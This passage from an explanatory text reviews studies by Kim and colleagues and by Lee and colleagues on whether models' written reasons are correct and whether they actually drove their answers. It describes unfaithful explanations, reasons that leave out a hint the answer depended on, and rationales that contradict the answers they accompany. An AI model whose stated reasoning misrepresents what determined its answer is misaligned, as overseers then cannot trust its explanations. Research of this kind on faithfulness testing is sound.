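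| | Original model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right reason | 9,776 | 20,454 | 21,393 |
| Right answer, wrong reason | 837 | 836 | 339 |
| Wrong answer, right reason | 16,470 | 7,995 | 7,664 |
| Wrong answer, wrong reason | 2,394 | 192 | 81 |

Fine-tuning more than doubled the number of fully correct responses but left the number of right answers with wrong reasons almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning then reduced that number from 836 to 339. A fifth of the reward was for matching the reference links, so the training directly improved the score that Kim and colleagues used to judge it, which makes the fall less surprising.

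If the model had worked out its answers from its reasons, right reasons should have been more common among its right answers than its wrong ones. The original model gave right reasons for 92 per cent of its right answers and 87 per cent of its wrong ones, which is only a slight difference. After fine-tuning, the figures were 96 and 98 per cent. Users could therefore infer almost nothing from a right reason about whether the answer was right. The prompts included candidate chains from the databases, so the model could give a good reason just by copying one.

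### What the graders accept

The rule for a correct reason also accepts some chains that support the wrong answer. Suppose the model writes that B inhibits C, when B actually activates it. Two of the three links still match the reference chain and the path is connected, so the reason counts as correct even though it implies that C will go up. Kim and colleagues tested the score by reversing the effect of one important link in each of 160 reference chains. This lowered the share of matching links by only 21 percentage points on average, so most of these faulty chains would presumably still pass.

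In other cases the rule is too strict, because a model that describes a different but genuine route gets no credit. The reference chains are also not firmly established. A biologist checked 160 of them against the literature and judged 58 per cent supported, 39 per cent uncertain and 3 per cent unsupported. Only 26 per cent had evidence for every necessary link. A "right reason" in this test is therefore one that agrees with a reasonable hypothesis about the cell.

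However, the improvement from training doesn't depend entirely on these chains. Kim and colleagues also used a rule-based program to rate the biological support for the models' reasons from 0 to 1, without information about which model wrote them. The original model averaged 0.57, and both trained versions averaged 0.87. Chains that the researchers deliberately corrupted scored 0.05 for support but had a perfect score for coherence, so a coherent explanation can have almost no basis in biology.

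Some tasks have no single right reason to compare a model's reason with. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, asked vision-language models whether a picture persuasively conveyed a message. They took the correct labels from people's ratings and kept only pictures on which at least 75 per cent of the votes agreed. The models often treated anything related to the message as proof that the picture was persuasive. For the message "Make coffee at home", one model cited the coffee machine in a picture that people had found unpersuasive.

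Lee and colleagues had three people judge whether each of 240 randomly sampled rationales used for training was valid. The judges considered whether the rationale's claims about the picture were true and whether its reasoning supported the answer. They did not have to agree with the answer, so a valid rationale can accompany a wrong prediction.

In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues used language models to grade the rationales on two measures of validity. *Groundedness* is the share of rationales whose claims the picture supports, and *consistency* is the share that support the model's own answer. The table gives averages for four small models. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on persuasive pictures and its accuracy on unpersuasive ones, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

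| Training | Balanced accuracy | Groundedness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 61.5% | 90.3% |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 65.8% | 67.6% | 91.8% |
| Trained on written rationales | 74.5% | 79.3% | 99.1% |

The models trained on rationales did best on all three measures. But models trained on labels alone, which gave no rationales, averaged 73.3 per cent accuracy, so training on rationales improved the explanations much more than the answers. The groundedness figures are approximate, because the grading model's balanced accuracy was only 80 per cent when Lee and colleagues compared it with human judges.

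Models rewarded only for right answers could reach them with poor rationales. In one set of results, 27 of the 31 ungrounded rationales came with a correct answer. One of these described a box with a red cross on it as a gift box.

### Sound reasons that did not produce the answer

All these counts are based on the reasons a model wrote, which may not be what determined its answer. If a vision-language model recognised a kitchen by the estate agent's logo but correctly wrote that there was an oven, a grader would count the decision as right for the right reason, although the explanation would be unfaithful.

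A bad explanation can also be faithful. If a model really called a text machine-written because of its grammatical errors, then citing those errors is an accurate account of a wrong reason. The 50 right answers that GPT-4o explained badly may therefore include some based on bad evidence and others based on good evidence but explained wrongly. The graders couldn't tell these apart, because they saw only the text, the answer and the explanation.

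Language models produce text piece by piece, and each piece can depend only on what came before. Ji and colleagues' prompt asked for the answer first, so the written explanation can't have influenced the answer, though it may still describe what did. In Kim and colleagues' format, the model writes its reasoning, then the answer, and then the list of links that the program grades.

Lee and colleagues' models wrote the rationale before the answer, so the rationale could have affected the answer. Sometimes it evidently didn't, because the answer contradicted it. For the message "Do not place flammable items near the gas stove", one model wrote that the picture was persuasive and then answered "no", which was correct. In that set of results, 17 of the 21 answers that contradicted their rationales were correct.

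Better rationales don't necessarily lead to better answers. Lee and colleagues found that 22.6 per cent of their training rationales failed a test of groundedness or consistency. They had GPT-5 revise those and trained four models on the revised set. Compared with training on the original rationales, accuracy rose by less than a point for two models and fell by more than a point for the other two.

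### Changing the prompt or the picture

A hint test can show that a model's stated reason leaves something out. The tester asks the same question several times with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is "down", and several times without it. If the model consistently switches to "down" when the hint is present, the hint influenced the answer. A stated reason that doesn't mention the hint has then left out something the answer depended on. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have had enough other evidence for the same answer.

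Kim and colleagues made a comparison of this kind by asking the same questions with and without the candidate chains in the prompt. Elbakian and Carton had also added evidence to a prompt, but to find out whether it would correct errors. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without the chains, then the result with them. With three possible answers, guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 33 per cent. The row for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger OpenAI model, is based on a sample of about 2,000 questions.

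| Model | Reference links in the stated reason | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 13.5%, 84.0% | 34.3%, 36.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 34.2%, 97.9% | 67.7%, 68.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, after reinforcement learning | 39.2%, 97.9% | 69.5%, 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.5%, 82.3% | 44.0%, 43.7% |

The chains greatly improved the stated reasons but barely changed the accuracy of the answers. Without them, the model trained by reinforcement learning gave a right answer with a wrong reason in 42 per cent of cases, averaged across the ten parts of the test, compared with less than 1 per cent with them. The model seems to have predicted the result about equally well whether or not it could state the mechanism. These are averages, though, so the chains may have corrected some answers and spoiled a similar number of others.

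When Kim and colleagues put the reference chains in the prompt, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 67.7 to 79.2 per cent. They had selected those chains to fit the observed results, so the prompt partly revealed the answer. A chain in the prompt could therefore affect the model's answers, although the ordinary candidate chains made little difference to its accuracy.

Another approach is to alter the evidence that the model cites. Lee and colleagues did this with pictures:

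1. GPT-5 reads the rationale and writes an instruction to weaken the evidence it cites.
2. An image-editing model alters the picture accordingly.
3. The vision-language model judges the altered picture.
4. The rationale passes if the model now gives its original answer a lower probability.

A model could pass this test about half the time by chance, because any edit will raise or lower the probability a little. Lee and colleagues therefore also made visible edits that were irrelevant to the message. The table shows how often the probability fell, averaged over the four models.

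| Training | Cited evidence weakened | Irrelevant edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 54.4% |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 59.2% | 46.2% |
| Trained on written rationales | 65.7% | 46.7% |

Weakening the cited evidence had more effect than an irrelevant edit in every row, so the answers depended to some extent on what the rationales mentioned. After training on rationales, the pass rate fell from 75.1 to 65.7 per cent, from which Lee and colleagues conclude that the training made the models' answers less sensitive to the cited evidence. The rate for irrelevant edits also fell, and the gap between the two kinds of edit went from 21 points to 19, so most of the apparent loss may come from a change in how the models react to any edit. The models rewarded only for right answers had the smallest gap, 13 points.

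The test has other weaknesses. A rationale passes even if the probability falls only slightly and the answer stays the same, although most of the rationales that passed still did so when Lee and colleagues required a larger fall. People who compared a sample of the original and edited pictures found that only about three-quarters of the edits changed persuasiveness in the intended direction. Lee and colleagues also warn that their measures can't establish that a model relied on its stated rationale. A coffee machine in the picture may affect the answer directly, whatever the model writes about it.

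A more direct test would change the written reason but not the question. In the gene example, a tester could stop the model before it answers, change "B activates C" to "B inhibits C" in its reasoning, and let it continue. If the answer changed from "down" to "up", the written reason would have affected it. The test works only when the model writes its reason before its answer. The tester would also have to vary evidence that the reason doesn't mention, because a model that cites the oven may also be relying on the logo.
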